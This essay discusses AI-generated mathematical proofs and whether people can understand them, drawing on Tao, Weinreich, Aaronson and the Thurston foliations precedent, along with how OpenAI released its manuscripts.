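Models already do some of the work of making proofs understandable. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept offline. Referees judged the exposition as well as the mathematics. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The test was easier than digesting an unfamiliar proof, since the person who contributed each problem already knew a solution. AI models also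 helped Rubinstein write the working guide to the Riemann proof.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, regards using AI to explain AI-generated mathematics as part of the problem. Anthropic's model Fable found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the conjecture that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. People could check the counterexample by hand, but it was hard to see where it came from. Tao published a "digestion" of it and disclosed that he was reporting AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

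The comparison is unfair to readers, because a novice who only relays moves may learn nothing, while someone who reads a good explanation can learn from it whoever wrote it. Weinreich's better argument is that people understand best what they have written up themselves, so reading a model's account cannot replace writing one. But the researchers who reworked the matrix proof did write new arguments. Digesting a proof can involve more creative work than refereeing, which Weinreich expects to be boring.

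Some opaque proofs may just need rewriting. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests searching equivalent versions of a proof for one that people can understand, mainly by replacing repeated patterns with named ideas. A program could do much of this, though the short Lean proof about the calculator numbers showed that brevity alone is a poor guide to how understandable a proof is.

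Models might also do most of the understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do new things with them, but notes that both the understanding and the applications could instead be left to AI. Mathematics might then keep producing useful results, and the people who lost out would be those who wanted to know why the results are true.

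### Is the reward to blame, or the speed?

The reward could explain why some proofs are hard to read, since a correctness reward gives a confusing argument the same score as a clear one. But the rewards used to train the models behind the autumn proofs are not public, and a developer can ask for a better explanation after the proof is finished.

Other difficulties came from how OpenAI released the manuscripts. The company published them all in one day, mostly without prompts or summaries of the attempts. It listed itself as the author and named no people, so a puzzled specialist had nobody to ask about false starts or invite to give a talk. A different training reward would not have changed any of this. Slower publication, with a named expert for each result, would have helped even with the same proofs.

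Proving theorems faster than others can absorb them can harm a field even without AI. As a young man, Thurston rapidly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", although many approachable questions remained. Thurston thought this happened because his papers assumed background that few readers shared, and because newcomers saw little chance of finding understanding or earning credit for themselves.

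Better explanations would have helped with the first of these, but perhaps not with the second. A model trained to write very clear proofs could still solve the problems that students would have learned from. Willison (2026) quoted Tao's warning that good open problems are becoming scarce, and that even a rumour of progress can now set off a massive AI effort before the original project has reached its potential. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas secret.

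Juhász expects solved problems to lead to deeper ones, as they always have. The matrix result fits this so far, since it attracted researchers. But researchers took a couple of years to leave the field of foliations, so the first two months after the October release are too short to show which pattern will prevail.
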